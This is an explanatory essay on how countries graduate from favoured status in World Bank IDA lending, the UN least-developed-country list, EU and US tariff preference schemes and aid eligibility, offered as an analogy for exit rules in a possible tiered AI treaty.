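# Graduation from Development Finance and Trade Preferences, and What It Teaches About Exit from AI Treaty Tiers

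## What graduation means in aid and trade programmes

In development finance and trade policy, a country graduates when it loses a favoured status because it has met the criteria for leaving. The World Bank lends to its poorer members on very favourable terms. Richer countries charge lower tariffs on goods from developing countries. The United Nations keeps a list of least developed countries (LDCs), which can claim better treatment than other developing countries get. Each of these benefits has rules for ending it once a country has progressed. An international agreement on artificial intelligence that sorted states into tiers by capability would need such rules too, because a state's capability can change faster than a treaty can. No such treaty is in force, but aid and trade officials have been deciding for decades which countries should graduate and when.

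### Who grants the benefits, and why they were temporary

The International Development Association (IDA) is the part of the World Bank that gives grants and low-cost loans to poorer countries. The Bank's other main lender to governments, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), serves creditworthy countries on terms closer to the market's. IDA's terms are much more generous. For the poorest borrowers, the World Bank's *IDA20 Mid-Term Review* (2023) lists grants and interest-free credits with 38 to 50 years to repay.

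IDA's charter, the *IDA Articles of Agreement*, has barred it since September 1960 from financing anything that private lenders would fund on reasonable terms or that an IBRD loan could cover. A country therefore loses its claim on IDA because it has become able to borrow elsewhere, not because it has done anything wrong. IDA's money is also limited, so the World Bank wants its relatively richer borrowers to leave in good time and free up more for poorer ones.

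Tariff preferences work differently, because no single body grants them. Under the Generalised System of Preferences (GSP), each richer importer runs its own scheme and chooses which developing countries benefit. These schemes need an exception from world trade law, which normally requires a member to offer all its trading partners the same tariff. According to the United Nations' *Legal basis for preferential market access for goods from least developed countries*, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), first allowed an exception in 1971 with a temporary waiver. They made it permanent in 1979 with the decision known as the Enabling Clause, GATT's *Differential and More Favourable Treatment Reciprocity and Fuller Participation of Developing Countries* (1979).

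The clause made the permission to discriminate permanent, but it gave no country a permanent place among the beneficiaries. In paragraph 7, developing members accept that their capacity to make trade concessions should grow with their economies, and that they would then "participate more fully" in the ordinary rights and obligations. The clause sets no income threshold or timetable. An importer that withdraws a preference must notify the other members and consult any that object, but it decides which countries to drop and when.

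LDC status comes from the UN, which has kept the list since 1971 and places countries on it by income, human assets (roughly, health and education) and vulnerability to shocks. The Committee for Development Policy, a UN expert body, reviews every three years which countries belong on it. The status itself brings no money, but other governments attach benefits to it. According to the United Nations, developed countries promised at a WTO conference in Hong Kong in 2005 to admit all LDC goods free of duties and quotas, or at least 97 per cent of product lines if they had difficulty admitting them all. A separate waiver, now running to 2029, lets developing countries give LDCs trade preferences too.

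### Income per head and the Atlas method

Most exit rules start from gross national income (GNI) per capita, which is the income of a country's residents divided by its population. To compare countries, statisticians convert that figure into dollars, and the result depends a good deal on the exchange rate they use. A currency can lose a fifth of its value in a year when the country's output hardly changes.

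The World Bank's answer is the Atlas method, which dates in its current form from 1989, according to the World Bank. It replaces the market exchange rate with a three-year average, after correcting the two older rates for inflation:

Atlas rate = ⅓ × [e(t−2) × R(t−2) + e(t−1) × R(t−1) + e(t)]

Here e is the average exchange rate in a given year, in local currency per dollar, and R is the rise in local prices since that year divided by the rise in international prices over the same period.

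The World Bank publishes a worked example of a country with 15 million people and an income of 150 billion in its own currency. Over three years, its currency falls from 3 to 4 to 5 units per dollar. At the latest rate, income per head is $2,000. A plain average of the three rates is 4, which gives a misleading $2,500 because it converts this year's inflated income at rates from years when prices were lower. The Atlas method first adjusts the older rates for the difference between local and international inflation. Local prices have risen by 50 per cent since the first year and international prices by 10 per cent, so the rate of 3 becomes 3 × 1.50 ÷ 1.10, or about 4.09. The same adjustment raises the second year's rate from 4 to about 4.58. The average of 4.09, 4.58 and 5 is 4.56, which gives an income per head of $2,194. A scheme with an income limit of $2,100 would keep this country in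 at the latest market rate but count it as over the limit under the Atlas method.

Smoothing the exchange rate does not prevent revised population or GDP estimates from moving a country between income classes. In the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), which explains that year's changes to the Bank's four classes, Togo moves from low to lower-middle income. Its economy had grown, but the deciding factor was a census that cut the population estimate by 11.7 per cent. Jordan went up a class after its statisticians found the economy to be nearly 10 per cent larger than they had thought. The World Bank's *FY26 Updated Country Income Classification for Analytical Purposes* (2025) shows Namibia dropping a class despite growth of 3.7 per cent, mainly because UN demographers had raised its population figure by 13.8 per cent. These classes are distinct from IDA's own cut-off, but they rest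 on the same measure, and other bodies, including the European Union, use them to decide which countries are eligible for their programmes.

### From IDA-only to IBRD-only

IDA applies two tests. The first compares a country's GNI per capita with the operational cut-off, which the World Bank adjusts every year ($1,315 in the year to June 2024). The second assesses creditworthiness, the country's ability to service new foreign debt at market interest rates over the longer term. The two results together determine a borrower's category, and the World Bank describes the usual path as follows.

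| Category | Income | Creditworthy for IBRD? | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDA-only | At or below the cut-off | No | Grants or interest-free credits over 38–50 years |
| Gap | Above the cut-off for more than two years | No | Low fixed interest, somewhat shorter repayment |
| Blend | Usually above the cut-off | To a limited extent | IDA credits on the gap terms, plus IBRD loans |
| IBRD-only | Usually above the cut-off | Yes | IBRD terms; no further access to IDA |

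In late 2023, fewer than half of IDA's 75 eligible countries were both below the income cut-off and uncreditworthy. The rest were in the gap or blend categories, where the Bank regards access as temporary and expects the government to work on its creditworthiness. That can take a long time; Pakistan has been a blend country since before 2000.

Guyana shows why income and creditworthiness need separate tests. High income starts a country's graduation from IDA but is not enough to complete it. Oil had lifted Guyana's income to $15,050 a head by the Bank's 2023 estimate, more than eleven times the cut-off. It was still a gap country because IBRD assesses creditworthiness only when the government asks, and Guyana had yet to go through that step.

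### The three levels of the EU scheme

The EU's version of GSP has its own levels, so a country can move within the scheme as well as out of it. The EU's revised rules are due to apply for ten years from 1 January 2027. *The New EU Generalised Scheme of Preferences* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), counts 65 beneficiaries under the new rules.

Standard GSP gives 11 countries lower or zero tariffs on two-thirds of product lines. Countries of lower-middle income or below qualify without applying. GSP+ removes the tariffs on those lines for economically vulnerable countries that ratify and carry out 32 international conventions on human rights, labour, the environment and good governance. Eight countries have it now, and all of them must reapply under the new rules. Everything But Arms (EBA) gives the 46 LDCs duty-free, quota-free access for every product except weapons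 and ammunition. EBA accounts for about half of all trade under the GSP scheme by value.

Leaving the UN's LDC list therefore moves a country out of EBA but not necessarily out of GSP. The country can move to the standard arrangement or apply for GSP+. Countries outside the LDC group leave the scheme when they reach upper-middle income, as classified by the World Bank. The EU also has a partial exit called product graduation, in which it withdraws preferences from one competitive group of a country's exports while the country stays a beneficiary. LDCs are exempt from product graduation.

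A country qualifies for GSP+ partly because it is economically weak and partly because it behaves well. It can lose its place on either ground, but only losing it through economic progress counts as graduation.

### Graduation and its neighbours

The reason a country lost a benefit matters for drawing lessons about exit rules, even though its exporters may face the same tariff whatever the reason. A simple way to identify the reason is to ask what would bring the benefit back. A graduated country would have to become poorer or weaker. A country that lost its benefit over conduct would have to change its behaviour. If a whole programme has expired, only the legislature that let it lapse can revive it, whatever the beneficiaries do. A country that gave up a benefit voluntarily would have to change its mind, and the grantor would still have to be willing.

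In 2019 the United States removed Turkey and India from its GSP. Both had entered through the same executive order in 1975, and President Trump gave notice of both removals on 4 March 2019 under the same section of the Trade Act of 1974. *Proclamation 9887* (Federal Register, 2019) ended Turkey's place from 17 May because of "its level of economic development". *Proclamation 9902* (Federal Register, 2019) ended India's from 5 June because India had not assured the United States of "equitable and reasonable access to its markets". India's income was not a ground for removal. In his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the Generalized System of Preferences Program Benefits*, Trump (2019) wrote that he had reached this view after "intensive engagement" with the Indian government.

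Turkey graduated, at least officially, while India lost its place in the programme over its conduct, but the consequences were much the same. Both countries also lost an exemption from special tariffs on solar cells and washing machines. India had been able to send nearly 2,000 products to the United States duty-free, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Trump voids India trade status* (2019). The Statesman (2019) put the cost to American businesses at more than $300 million a year in added tariffs.

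The proclamation presents Turkey's case as graduation, but the President had a great deal of discretion. The US Trade Representative had cited rising GNI per capita, falling poverty and more varied exports, according to a note from the law firm Thompson Hine, *Trump Administration Reduces Turkey's Section 232 Tariffs from 50 to 25 Percent* (2019). The proclamation itself contains no income figure or threshold that Turkey had crossed, and the statute lets the President weigh any economic factor he thinks appropriate. He also halved the tariff on Turkish steel at the same time.

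The clearest example of a whole programme expiring is the African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA), a US law of 2000 that gives eligible sub-Saharan countries duty-free entry for more than 1,800 products beyond those in GSP. It lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it. Congress restored it retroactively in February 2026, and in September 2026 extended it to the end of 2028. Every beneficiary lost and regained the preference, regardless of its income or record. Ethiopia did not regain it, as allAfrica's *U.S. Congress Clears AGOA Extension Through 2028* (2026) explains, because the United States had already removed it over the war in Tigray. Its return needs a separate decision by the President.

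South Africa may soon provide a harder case. It accounted for about half of the $8.23 billion in goods exported under AGOA in 2024, and the Sunday Times' *Trump signs two-year Agoa deal* (2026) reports that its government has had to defend its eligibility despite upper-middle-income status. Washington also objects to South African tariffs on American poultry, wine and spirits, and to restrictions on American pork. The income objection concerns merit and the trade objections concern conduct, so if the President drops South Africa from the list for 2027, outsiders will struggle to tell which kind of exit it was.

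Voluntary exit is rarer. IDA's Articles treat a member's withdrawal separately from its suspension, but a borrower gains little by giving up cheap loans. In trade, the closest equivalent is exchanging preferences for a trade agreement. India concluded a free trade agreement with the EU in 2026 and will leave the EU's GSP two years after that agreement starts to apply. The European Commission calls this graduating too, but India will leave because it negotiated something better, so it is better to keep the word for countries that meet a development criterion.

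A country can also keep its status without benefiting from it. The World Bank still classifies Zimbabwe as a blend country, but its lending programme there has been inactive since 2000 because the government is in arrears. Zimbabwe has not graduated, and clearing the arrears would allow lending to resume.

Many exits on merit remain after these cases are set aside, and their quality as evidence varies with the grantor. IDA's exits are the cleanest evidence, because its Articles allow only economic considerations in lending decisions, not political ones. By late 2023 eighteen graduates had reached the point where IDA could make them repay old credits faster, under a clause it has never used against a country still in the programme. The LDC list also has fixed criteria and a regular review. The EU's scheme ties exit to a published income class, though a country can also lose its benefits because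 of its conduct. American decisions are the weakest evidence, because the President can act on development or conduct under the same power and need not name a threshold for either. Even at IDA, the criterion does not determine when a country leaves. The Bank's staff have no formula for how long a country may take, and they judge each case individually.

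## Income thresholds and other exit criteria

Exit criteria determine which countries are considered for exit, but not when they leave. Every scheme starts from income per head, either directly or through the World Bank's income classes. IDA also assesses creditworthiness, the UN adds scores for human development and vulnerability, and the trade schemes add a country's share of the importer's market.

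### IDA's cut-off, credit test and small economies exception

The World Bank's fiscal year (FY) runs from July to June and is named for the year in which it ends. *A Better Outcome for the Poorest* (Mathiasen, Landers and Martinez, 2026), a Center for Global Development paper, gives IDA's cut-off as $1,325 for FY26. For FY27, it is $1,365. The Bank compares the cut-off with income in the last full calendar year, so income in 2025 determined a country's position in FY27. Because IDA waits more than two years before it moves a country to gap status, one good harvest or a short commodity boom does not change the country's loan terms.

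According to the World Bank, its assessors base the credit test on eight factors rather than a single number: political risk, foreign debt and liquidity, public finances, the balance of payments, economic structure and growth prospects, monetary and exchange-rate policy, the financial sector, and company debt. A country that does well on the test can leave IDA before its income reaches the cut-off. Such a country would normally have large export earnings and reserves, a good credit rating and a record of borrowing on international markets.

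Mathiasen and colleagues think the test is too strict. They want the IBRD to give more weight to a borrower's record of selling bonds to private investors, changes in the rating agencies' methods, and how much lenders have recovered after defaults. The Bank calls its assessments robust and points out that nine of the twelve former graduates it readmitted between FY89 and FY17 restructured their foreign debts. That is decent evidence that the Bank recognises a country in trouble, but not that it avoids the error its critics allege, which is keeping countries in IDA that could have serviced IBRD loans.

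The income test also has an exception for small island economies. Since 1985 the Bank has let them keep IDA's best terms after their income crosses the cut-off. It reasons that a tiny domestic market, one or two exports, high transport costs and exposure to shocks make them weaker than their income suggests. An island under the exception gets interest-free credits with 40 years to repay and no repayments for the first ten. If it is not creditworthy, it stays IDA-only instead of becoming a gap country, which keeps it eligible for grants. By late 2023, seventeen islands had the exception, with incomes from $1,610 a head in Comoros to $11,160 in St Lucia, and only St Kitts and Nevis had ever left it.

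In 2019 the Bank wrote down conditions for letting in an island that borrows only from the IBRD. Its income per person must be no higher than the IBRD's "graduation discussion income", the level at which the Bank starts talking to a borrower about leaving the IBRD as well ($7,855 in FY26). It must be highly vulnerable to natural disasters or climate change, have limited access to commercial credit, and be unable to borrow enough from the IBRD on terms it can afford. Fiji entered on this basis in July 2019.

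The same revision allowed tighter terms for islands that had grown rich, but only after three consecutive years above the high-income line, then $13,845, and only if their risk of debt distress was low. No island had met these conditions by late 2023. The seventeen islands' incomes were on average 74 per cent above the cut-off when they received the exception and 345 per cent above it by FY24. The Bank's management therefore proposed moving islands to the less generous blend terms after two consecutive years above the graduation discussion income. It also proposed opening the exception to mainland states of up to 1.5 million people. Belize, Eswatini and Suriname looked likely to qualify.

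### The UN's three indices

The UN's test for leaving the LDC list uses income and two scores that run from 0 to 100. The human assets index combines six indicators of health and education, such as deaths among under-fives, stunting and adult literacy. The economic and environmental vulnerability index combines eight, including remoteness, dependence on a few exports and the number of people affected by disasters. A high score is good on the first index and bad on the second.

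A country becomes eligible to leave the least developed country category when it meets two of the three criteria at two successive reviews, which are held every three years. It can also qualify on income alone, but the threshold is much higher. The thresholds at the Committee for Development Policy's 2024 review, and Bangladesh's results, were as follows.

| Criterion | To join the list | To leave it | Bangladesh, 2024 |
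|---|---|---|---|
| GNI per capita | $1,088 or below | $1,306 or above | $2,684 |
| Human assets index | 60 or below | 66 or above | 77.5 |
| Vulnerability index | 36 or above | 32 or below | 21.9 |
| Income alone | – | $3,918 or above | $2,684 |

Bangladesh met all three ordinary criteria, although it needed to meet only two. Its income would have had to fall by half before it failed the income criterion. It did not reach the level that allows exit on income alone, but it did not need to. It had also met the criteria at the 2018 and 2021 reviews, so it cannot justify its later attempt to postpone its exit by arguing that it barely qualified.

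The income threshold for joining the list follows the top of the World Bank's low-income class, averaged over three years. The threshold for leaving is 20 per cent higher, and the threshold for leaving on income alone is three times the ordinary leaving threshold. The gaps between the joining and leaving thresholds keep a country near the boundary from going on and off the list with every review. A cut-off without such a gap, like IDA's, has to rely on waiting periods for stability.

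A country needs to meet only two of the three criteria to leave the list, so a good score on one can make up for a bad score on another. Vanuatu left the list in 2020 with a vulnerability score that would still have counted towards joining it.

The UN and IDA can also disagree about whether a country is ready to graduate. At the end of 2023 the World Bank still classified Bangladesh as a gap country, with an income more than twice IDA's cut-off and about 5 per cent of its people below the Bank's poverty line of $2.15 a day. Bangladesh had passed the UN's graduation test twice by then, but its government had not yet asked for the credit assessment it needed to borrow from the IBRD.

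### Income class and market share in trade schemes

The EU removes a country from standard GSP when the World Bank has classed it as upper-middle or high income for three consecutive years before the Commission updates its list. The European Union's *Regulation on applying a generalised scheme of tariff preferences* (2026) gives two reasons: these countries can diversify their exports without help, and their presence in the scheme puts competitive pressure on poorer exporters.

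The three years must be consecutive, so a single year back in a lower class restarts the count. A country can miss a threshold by very little. According to the Manila Bulletin's *Vietnam overtakes Philippines in national income per capita* (2025), upper-middle income began at $4,496 for FY26, and the Philippines fell just short at $4,470. The Philippines moved up a year later.

American law sets a much higher mandatory limit. Under the Trade Act of 1974, the President must end a country's GSP benefits once the World Bank classifies it as high income, which in FY26 meant gross national income per person above $13,935. Below that level, the President may remove a country because of its level of development, which is how Turkey lost its benefits without reaching the high-income threshold.

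Both schemes also take preferences away product by product. The American equivalent of the EU's product graduation is the "competitive need limitation".

| | EU, from January 2027 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Preference ends when | the country supplies more than 47% of EU imports from all GSP beneficiaries | the country supplies half or more of all US imports, or exceeds a dollar cap ($225 million in 2026) |
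| Special rates | 37% for textiles and for clothing; 17.5% for live plants, for fats and oils, and for minerals | None |
| Unit | Broad sections of the tariff | Single tariff lines |
| Period | Average of three years | One calendar year |
| Exempt | GSP+ and EBA countries | LDCs and AGOA countries |

A single exceptional year can push a country over an American limit, although the President may waive it. The EU averages over three years to remove the effect of such swings. But an EU section covers so many products that exporters without a large share of any of them can lose the preference. A country that sells a lot of one kind of plastic, for example, can lose the preference for its other plastics too.

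The EU counts only imports from beneficiaries when it calculates a country's share, so the share can rise simply because another country leaves the scheme. Suppose the EU buys €1,000 million of footwear a year from GSP countries, including €400 million from country A and €300 million from country B. A's share is 40 per cent and it keeps its preference. If B then leaves the scheme, the total falls to €700 million and A's share rises to 57 per cent, above the 47 per cent threshold, even though A's exports have not changed. The regulation allows the Commission to adjust the percentages when the list of countries changes, so that product graduation keeps roughly the same weight overall. India's departure will be the first large test of that power. The Commission also reviews the suspended sections every three years and can restore a preference if the country's share has fallen.

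GSP+ countries are exempt from product graduation because the EU treats their dependence on a few exports as a sign of vulnerability. A country counts as vulnerable if its seven largest product sections make up more than 75 per cent of what it sells to the EU under the scheme, averaged over three years. The EU has eased this test so that more countries leaving the LDC list can pass it. Relying on one export industry may therefore help a country under GSP+, while under standard GSP the same industry could grow until it lost its preference.

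### Thresholds that do not keep pace with the world

The World Bank adjusts its income thresholds for inflation every July. It uses the average change in prices across China, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the euro area, converted to dollars, so exchange rate movements can cause a threshold to fall. The upper-middle-income threshold that the Philippines just missed in 2025 was lower than the year before. This method keeps the thresholds constant in real terms but does not account for real growth in the rest of the world.

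IDA's operational cut-off has grown much more slowly than world income. When the World Bank introduced it in FY89, it was 17.4 per cent of world GNI per capita. By FY24, according to the Bank, it had dropped to 10.3 per cent. The cut-off that year was $1,315. At 17.4 per cent, it would by the Bank's figures have been $2,225, or 69 per cent higher.

If the cut-off had kept its original level relative to world income, it would have been $2,225. Seven of the fourteen active blend countries in FY24 had incomes below that level: Cameroon, the Republic of Congo, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan, Timor-Leste and Uzbekistan. All seven were above the actual cut-off, which made them candidates for eventual graduation.

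Whether the drift is a fault depends on the line's purpose. If IDA exists to lift countries above a fixed standard of living, a line constant in real terms is correct, and fewer countries should fall below it as the world grows richer. But IDA's Articles direct its money to the "less-developed areas" of the world, which the Bank interprets as relative poverty, and a relative standard should rise with the average. The drafters of an AI agreement would face the same choice when defining a tier, because a tier based on a fixed level of capability would soon include different countries from one based on a fixed distance behind the leading states.

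The Bank has declined to raise the cut-off. Its reviews concluded that a higher line would hardly change the demand for IDA's money and might have unintended effects on its finances. Instead, it has been lenient about exits, and says that the erosion of the line has called for caution in applying it. As the income standard for readmitting former borrowers, management proposed the average income of gap and blend countries, excluding small states, rather than the cut-off. That average was $2,226 in FY24, almost exactly where the original line would have been had it not eroded.

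The dollar cap in the American scheme has drifted for a different reason. It rises by a fixed sum each year, while the value of trade tends to grow by a percentage, so the limit tightens without any decision by Congress. The cap was $75 million in 1996 and rises by $5 million a year, which was an increase of nearly 7 per cent in the first year but little more than 2 per cent by 2026.

Nigeria has been a blend country since FY14, and its income of $2,140 in 2022 was far above the cut-off, but in FY27 it is below the cut-off again. The currency probably explains most of the fall. Nigeria stopped defending the naira's exchange rate in June 2023, and the naira then lost about two-thirds of its value against the dollar, while Nigerian output did not shrink by anywhere near that much. The Atlas method averages three years of exchange rates, so the loss entered the income figures in stages, and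 the estimate for 2025 was the first in which all three years included some of the new rate. Falling below the cut-off does not by itself end Nigeria's access to IBRD loans, which depends on creditworthiness, but Nigeria no longer meets the income test for exit.

### How well income measures merit

If graduation is supposed to reward progress, the figure that triggers it should change only when a country progresses. According to the World Bank, the six countries that moved up an income class in July 2026 did so for mixed reasons. Viet Nam's exports grew by more than 15 per cent in each of the two previous years. The Philippines averaged 5.8 per cent growth over five years, spread across all its main industries. Sri Lanka had rebounded from its 2022 collapse and only narrowly crossed the threshold. Jordan's economy grew by a modest 2.8 per cent in 2025, and the country moved up mainly because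 its national accounts were revised. Togo moved up mainly because of its census.

Waiting periods can screen out temporary rises in income, such as a commodity boom that ends before the third year, but they don't help with statistical revisions. A larger estimate of the economy is permanent, so the country will still be above the threshold three years later. It is fair to say that such a country had been richer all along and was getting benefits it should already have lost, but its government and exporters will have had no growth to prepare them for the change.

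Governments that gain from a low income figure also compile most of the data behind it. A government near the cut-off for IDA eligibility has a motive to keep its reported income down, and it could do so without falsifying anything. National accounts based on old surveys miss new industries, so delaying the next round of surveys would keep the economy looking small. It is reasonable to suspect this, but hard to confirm from income figures alone, because a poor country with an underfunded statistics office will produce the same low estimates. Governments can also have reasons to report higher income. Jordan and Togo published revisions that moved them into a higher income class, which can reassure investors and please voters. High-income borrowers again have a motive to look poorer, because since FY19 the World Bank has added a surcharge to IBRD loans for countries that stay above the high-income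 line for more than two years.

Even an accurate income figure can mislead about development. Equatorial Guinea discovered large oil reserves in the 1990s, and income per head rose very steeply because the population was so small. Its graduation from IDA in FY99 was sound on the Bank's own terms, since oil revenue had transformed the country's capacity to service debt, which determines whether a country can manage without cheap loans. Its exit from the UN's LDC list in 2017 was more awkward, because it qualified under the income-only rule while its scores for human assets and vulnerability still fell short. The oil had raised average income much faster than it had improved health and schooling.

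The two exits suggest that income, combined with a credit assessment, gives a fair indication of whether a government can pay more for its loans, but that it needs the other indices to measure how well people live. The income-only rule ignores those indices in exactly the cases where they differ most from income.

### The 2026 debate on vulnerability and official aid

Donor governments are now arguing about whether to add such measures to the rules on official development assistance (ODA), the category in which they count their aid. The Development Assistance Committee (DAC), a group of donors within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), decides which recipients qualify. A country currently loses eligibility after three consecutive years above the World Bank's high-income line. The DAC is reviewing this rule, and the options include new criteria for vulnerability,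 fragility or access to financial markets. Small island states and their supporters are the main advocates of the vulnerability criterion, because income per head does not measure a country's exposure to hurricanes or a collapse in tourism.

Ritchie and Kenny (2026), in *Any Change to ODA Eligibility Should Lower the Graduation Criteria*, argue against adding vulnerability to income as a criterion for aid eligibility. They accept that income is a poor measure of welfare, but argue that a second criterion is worth adding only if officials can measure it, its effects are reasonably predictable, and it contains information that income does not. In their view, the vulnerability indices fail these tests. They cite a comparison of four such indices in which some countries' ranks differed by more than 100 places depending on the index. Two of the four correlate closely with GNI per capita, at 0.85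 and 0.69, while the other two correlate poorly with income and negatively with each other. They also point out that Barbados, which often features in the campaign for wider eligibility, is less vulnerable than Greece and Latvia, both of which are donors, on every index with full data.

The stronger half of this argument is that the indices disagree, and the World Bank's own figures support it. When the Bank tested ten small states outside IDA against three vulnerability indices, six counted as vulnerable on at least one and only Belize on all three. IDA's rule for islands requires vulnerability on only one of the three, so the condition is fairly easy to meet.

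The correlation with income is less decisive than Ritchie and Kenny suggest. A coefficient of 0.69 means the two measures share a little under half of their variation, so income leaves much of the index unexplained. No correlation can settle the other disagreement, which is that Ritchie and Kenny ask which measure best tracks how people live now, while the island states are asking for help with losses that have not happened yet. A country can have long life expectancy and good schools in the year before a hurricane destroys a third of its economy.

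Ritchie and Kenny propose that the DAC measure income by purchasing power parity (PPP), which converts incomes according to what money buys in each country, instead of the Atlas method. PPP income correlates more strongly than Atlas income with all nine welfare indicators they tested. Most of the improvements are modest. The correlation with life expectancy goes from 0.66 to 0.71, for example, and with child mortality from −0.49 to −0.55. The largest gains are for access to electricity, from 0.41 to 0.50, and the UN's human development index, from 0.73 to 0.82. PPP income is itself a component of the human development index, so part of that correlation is built in.

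Ritchie and Kenny's PPP measure would address some of the islands' complaint in another way, by accounting for local prices. Islands import much of what they consume over long distances, so their prices are high and their incomes buy less than the dollar figure implies. Ritchie and Kenny first set a PPP line at $32,300, the same position in the world ranking as the present high-income line. Under that line, Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados, Nauru, Seychelles and Costa Rica would become eligible again, and all but Costa Rica are islands. Turkey, Kazakhstan and Malaysia would lose eligibility.

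The proposal would then lower the line to $25,000, roughly the income of the United States when the DAC was founded. That would end eligibility for fourteen countries, including China, Mexico and Turkey, and would readmit Barbados and Nauru. The share of the world's population living in eligible countries would fall from 83 per cent to about 60 per cent. Donors spend only $5.5 billion of ODA in the countries that would drop out, so the change would not greatly increase aid to the remaining recipients. It would mainly affect aid between governments, since the multilateral lenders have their own rules and IDA's are already much stricter.

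PPP has drawbacks as an exit criterion. Statisticians have to compare the cost of living in countries where people buy very different things, and they survey prices in full only about every four years and extrapolate for the years between. The DAC would also have to choose its own line, because the World Bank publishes no PPP income classes. Ritchie and Kenny reply that the present line is already in dispute and that a three-year waiting period makes small delays in the data tolerable. They would make one exception and count humanitarian aid to any country with a UN humanitarian response plan as ODA, whatever the country's last recorded income.

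For other hard cases they would rely on the DAC's existing power to postpone a graduation, which requires unanimity. The DAC recently postponed the graduation of Montserrat, which had been above the high-income line for more than three years and was due to leave in 2026. The decision was controversial. Montserrat is a British territory, and Britain, which sits on the committee, lobbied for the postponement. No member government has the same reason to lobby for Barbados.

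## Who decides that a country must leave

Montserrat kept its eligibility for aid because the donors that apply the income rule can also agree to set it aside. Other schemes let different bodies decide whether a country leaves, and they differ most in what happens when nobody acts. In the EU's tariff scheme, a country that meets the exit criteria leaves unless the European Parliament or the member states object. At the UN and at IDA, such a country stays until somebody decides that it should leave. At the WTO, a member counts as a developing country for as long as it declares itself one.

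### Removal by rule in the EU and Britain

The European Union's regulation requires the Commission to review the list of beneficiaries every year. Once a country has met the three-year income test, the Commission adopts a "delegated act", which changes an annex without reopening the regulation itself. According to the European Outdoor Group, a trade association, Parliament and the member states then have two months to object, and can extend that by two more. If neither objects, the country loses its preferences on a date determined by the regulation.

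Indonesia is the latest country to lose its preferences under the EU's standard GSP. It was classified as upper-middle-income in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and its preferences end on 1 January 2027. It was the second-largest user of standard GSP after India, with €5.56 billion of sales to the EU under the scheme in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Generalised Scheme of Preferences covering the period 2023-2025* (2026). The Commission justified the removal by citing the three classifications, and the law did not require it to consider Indonesia's debts, poverty or prospects.

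Britain's Developing Countries Trading Scheme has the same three-year rule, and Indonesia met it on 1 July 2025, according to the UK government's *Country graduation from the Developing Countries Trading Scheme*. The EU and Britain both used the World Bank's income classification, so neither had to negotiate with Indonesia or with the other.

Sri Lanka shows how a rule and a judgment can lead to different results for the same country. The World Bank moved it up to upper-middle income in July 2026, which started its three-year count in the EU scheme. If it stays in that class in 2027 and 2028, it will lose its EU preferences at the start of 2030, regardless of the state of its debts. IDA readmitted Sri Lanka in December 2022 because it had defaulted on those debts, and still treats it as a gap country. By the European Commission's count, Mongolia has been in the upper-middle class for two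 years and Cabo Verde for one.

The Commission also decides on product graduation. It consults a committee of member states, but the committee's opinion does not bind it. According to a later Commission act, it suspended preferences on several groups of goods from India, Indonesia and Kenya for 2023 to 2025, based on trade figures from 2018 to 2020. An exporter could therefore pay the full tariff in 2025 because of what its country had sold in 2018. An Indian official quoted in LatestLY's *EU GSP Regulation To Impact Only 2.66% of India's Exports* said the latest suspension covered thirteen product sections, from plastics to railway locomotives. Leather was the only industrial section that had regained its preference.

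Removal by rule is still political, but the bargaining happens earlier, when legislators write the rule. The Commission proposed the new regulation in September 2021, and Parliament and the Council did not adopt it until June 2026. The European Union also gave the Commission a looser power to amend the list of eligible countries in the light of "their economic development, or their trade, financing and development needs". The Commission could try to use that wording to remove a country before its three years were up.

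### Expert advice and a vote at the UN

At the UN, experts assess whether a country is ready to leave the LDC list, but governments make the decision. Once a country has met the criteria at two successive reviews, the expert Committee for Development Policy can recommend that it leave. The recommendation goes to the Economic and Social Council, a body of 54 member states that oversees the UN's economic work, and then to the General Assembly, where every member has a vote. A country stays on the list until the Assembly has acted.

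The governments' influence is clearest in the timing. On 24 November 2021 the Assembly decided that Bangladesh, Laos and Nepal would leave, but gave them five years to prepare instead of the standard three so that they could recover from the pandemic, according to the United Nations' *Graduation of Bangladesh, Lao People’s Democratic Republic and Nepal*. On that schedule, Bangladesh would leave more than eight years after the experts first found it eligible in 2018. It has since sought a further postponement.

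A delay at the UN also delays exit from the EU's Everything But Arms arrangement, which follows the UN's list. Once a country has left the list, the Commission removes it from the arrangement after a transition, without any new assessment of its economy. Bhutan left the list in December 2023 and moves to standard GSP in January 2028, and São Tomé and Príncipe follows a year later. Bangladesh is the largest user of the whole EU scheme, with €19 billion of sales in 2024. When the Assembly gave Bangladesh two more years, it also postponed the largest exit the EU scheme is likely to see, and the Commission had no say in that decision.

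### Self-declared status at the WTO

WTO members decide for themselves whether they are developing countries. Those that claim the status get lighter obligations under many WTO agreements, such as longer deadlines for carrying them out. The WTO has no definition of the term, as the European Union's *Applying a generalised scheme of tariff preferences* (2026) points out. It therefore has no criterion for ending the status and no body to apply one. The Enabling Clause names nobody to judge when a member's economy has grown enough to take on fuller obligations. Other members can press a country to give up the status or negotiate for it to do so, but they have no procedure for taking it away.

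Importers that grant tariff preferences do not have to accept a country's claim to be developing. EU legislators, for instance, decided that countries that have completed the move from central planning to a market economy and become strong traders should not count as developing for GSP, even if they call themselves developing at the WTO. Countries cannot declare themselves LDCs, because the WTO uses the UN's list.

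A self-declared status works only for benefits that the other members are willing to give any country that asks. Where the benefit costs the grantor money, as tariff preferences and cheap loans do, the grantor has kept control over which countries qualify.

### IDA's path from one category to the next

IDA moves a country out in up to three steps, and a different party controls each one.

| Step | What starts it | Who decides | Deadline |
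|---|---|---|---|
| IDA-only to gap | Income above the cut-off for more than two years | The World Bank | Follows from the income figures |
| Gap to blend | The government asks for a credit assessment | The IBRD, through that assessment | None |
| Blend to IBRD-only | A review of the country's readiness | The IDA deputies, who represent donors and other members | None, but usually the end of a three-year funding round |

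The World Bank can move a country to gap status without the borrower's help, because it needs only the income figures. Blend status requires an assessment that the borrower must request, so a government that never asks can stay in the gap category indefinitely. It has a reason not to ask, since a good result brings it closer to losing IDA's loans, but also a reason to ask, since a blend country can borrow from the IBRD as well. Côte d'Ivoire became a blend country in FY26. Bangladesh was still a gap country that year, although, according to the World Bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank had already put it in its own blend category by late 2023.

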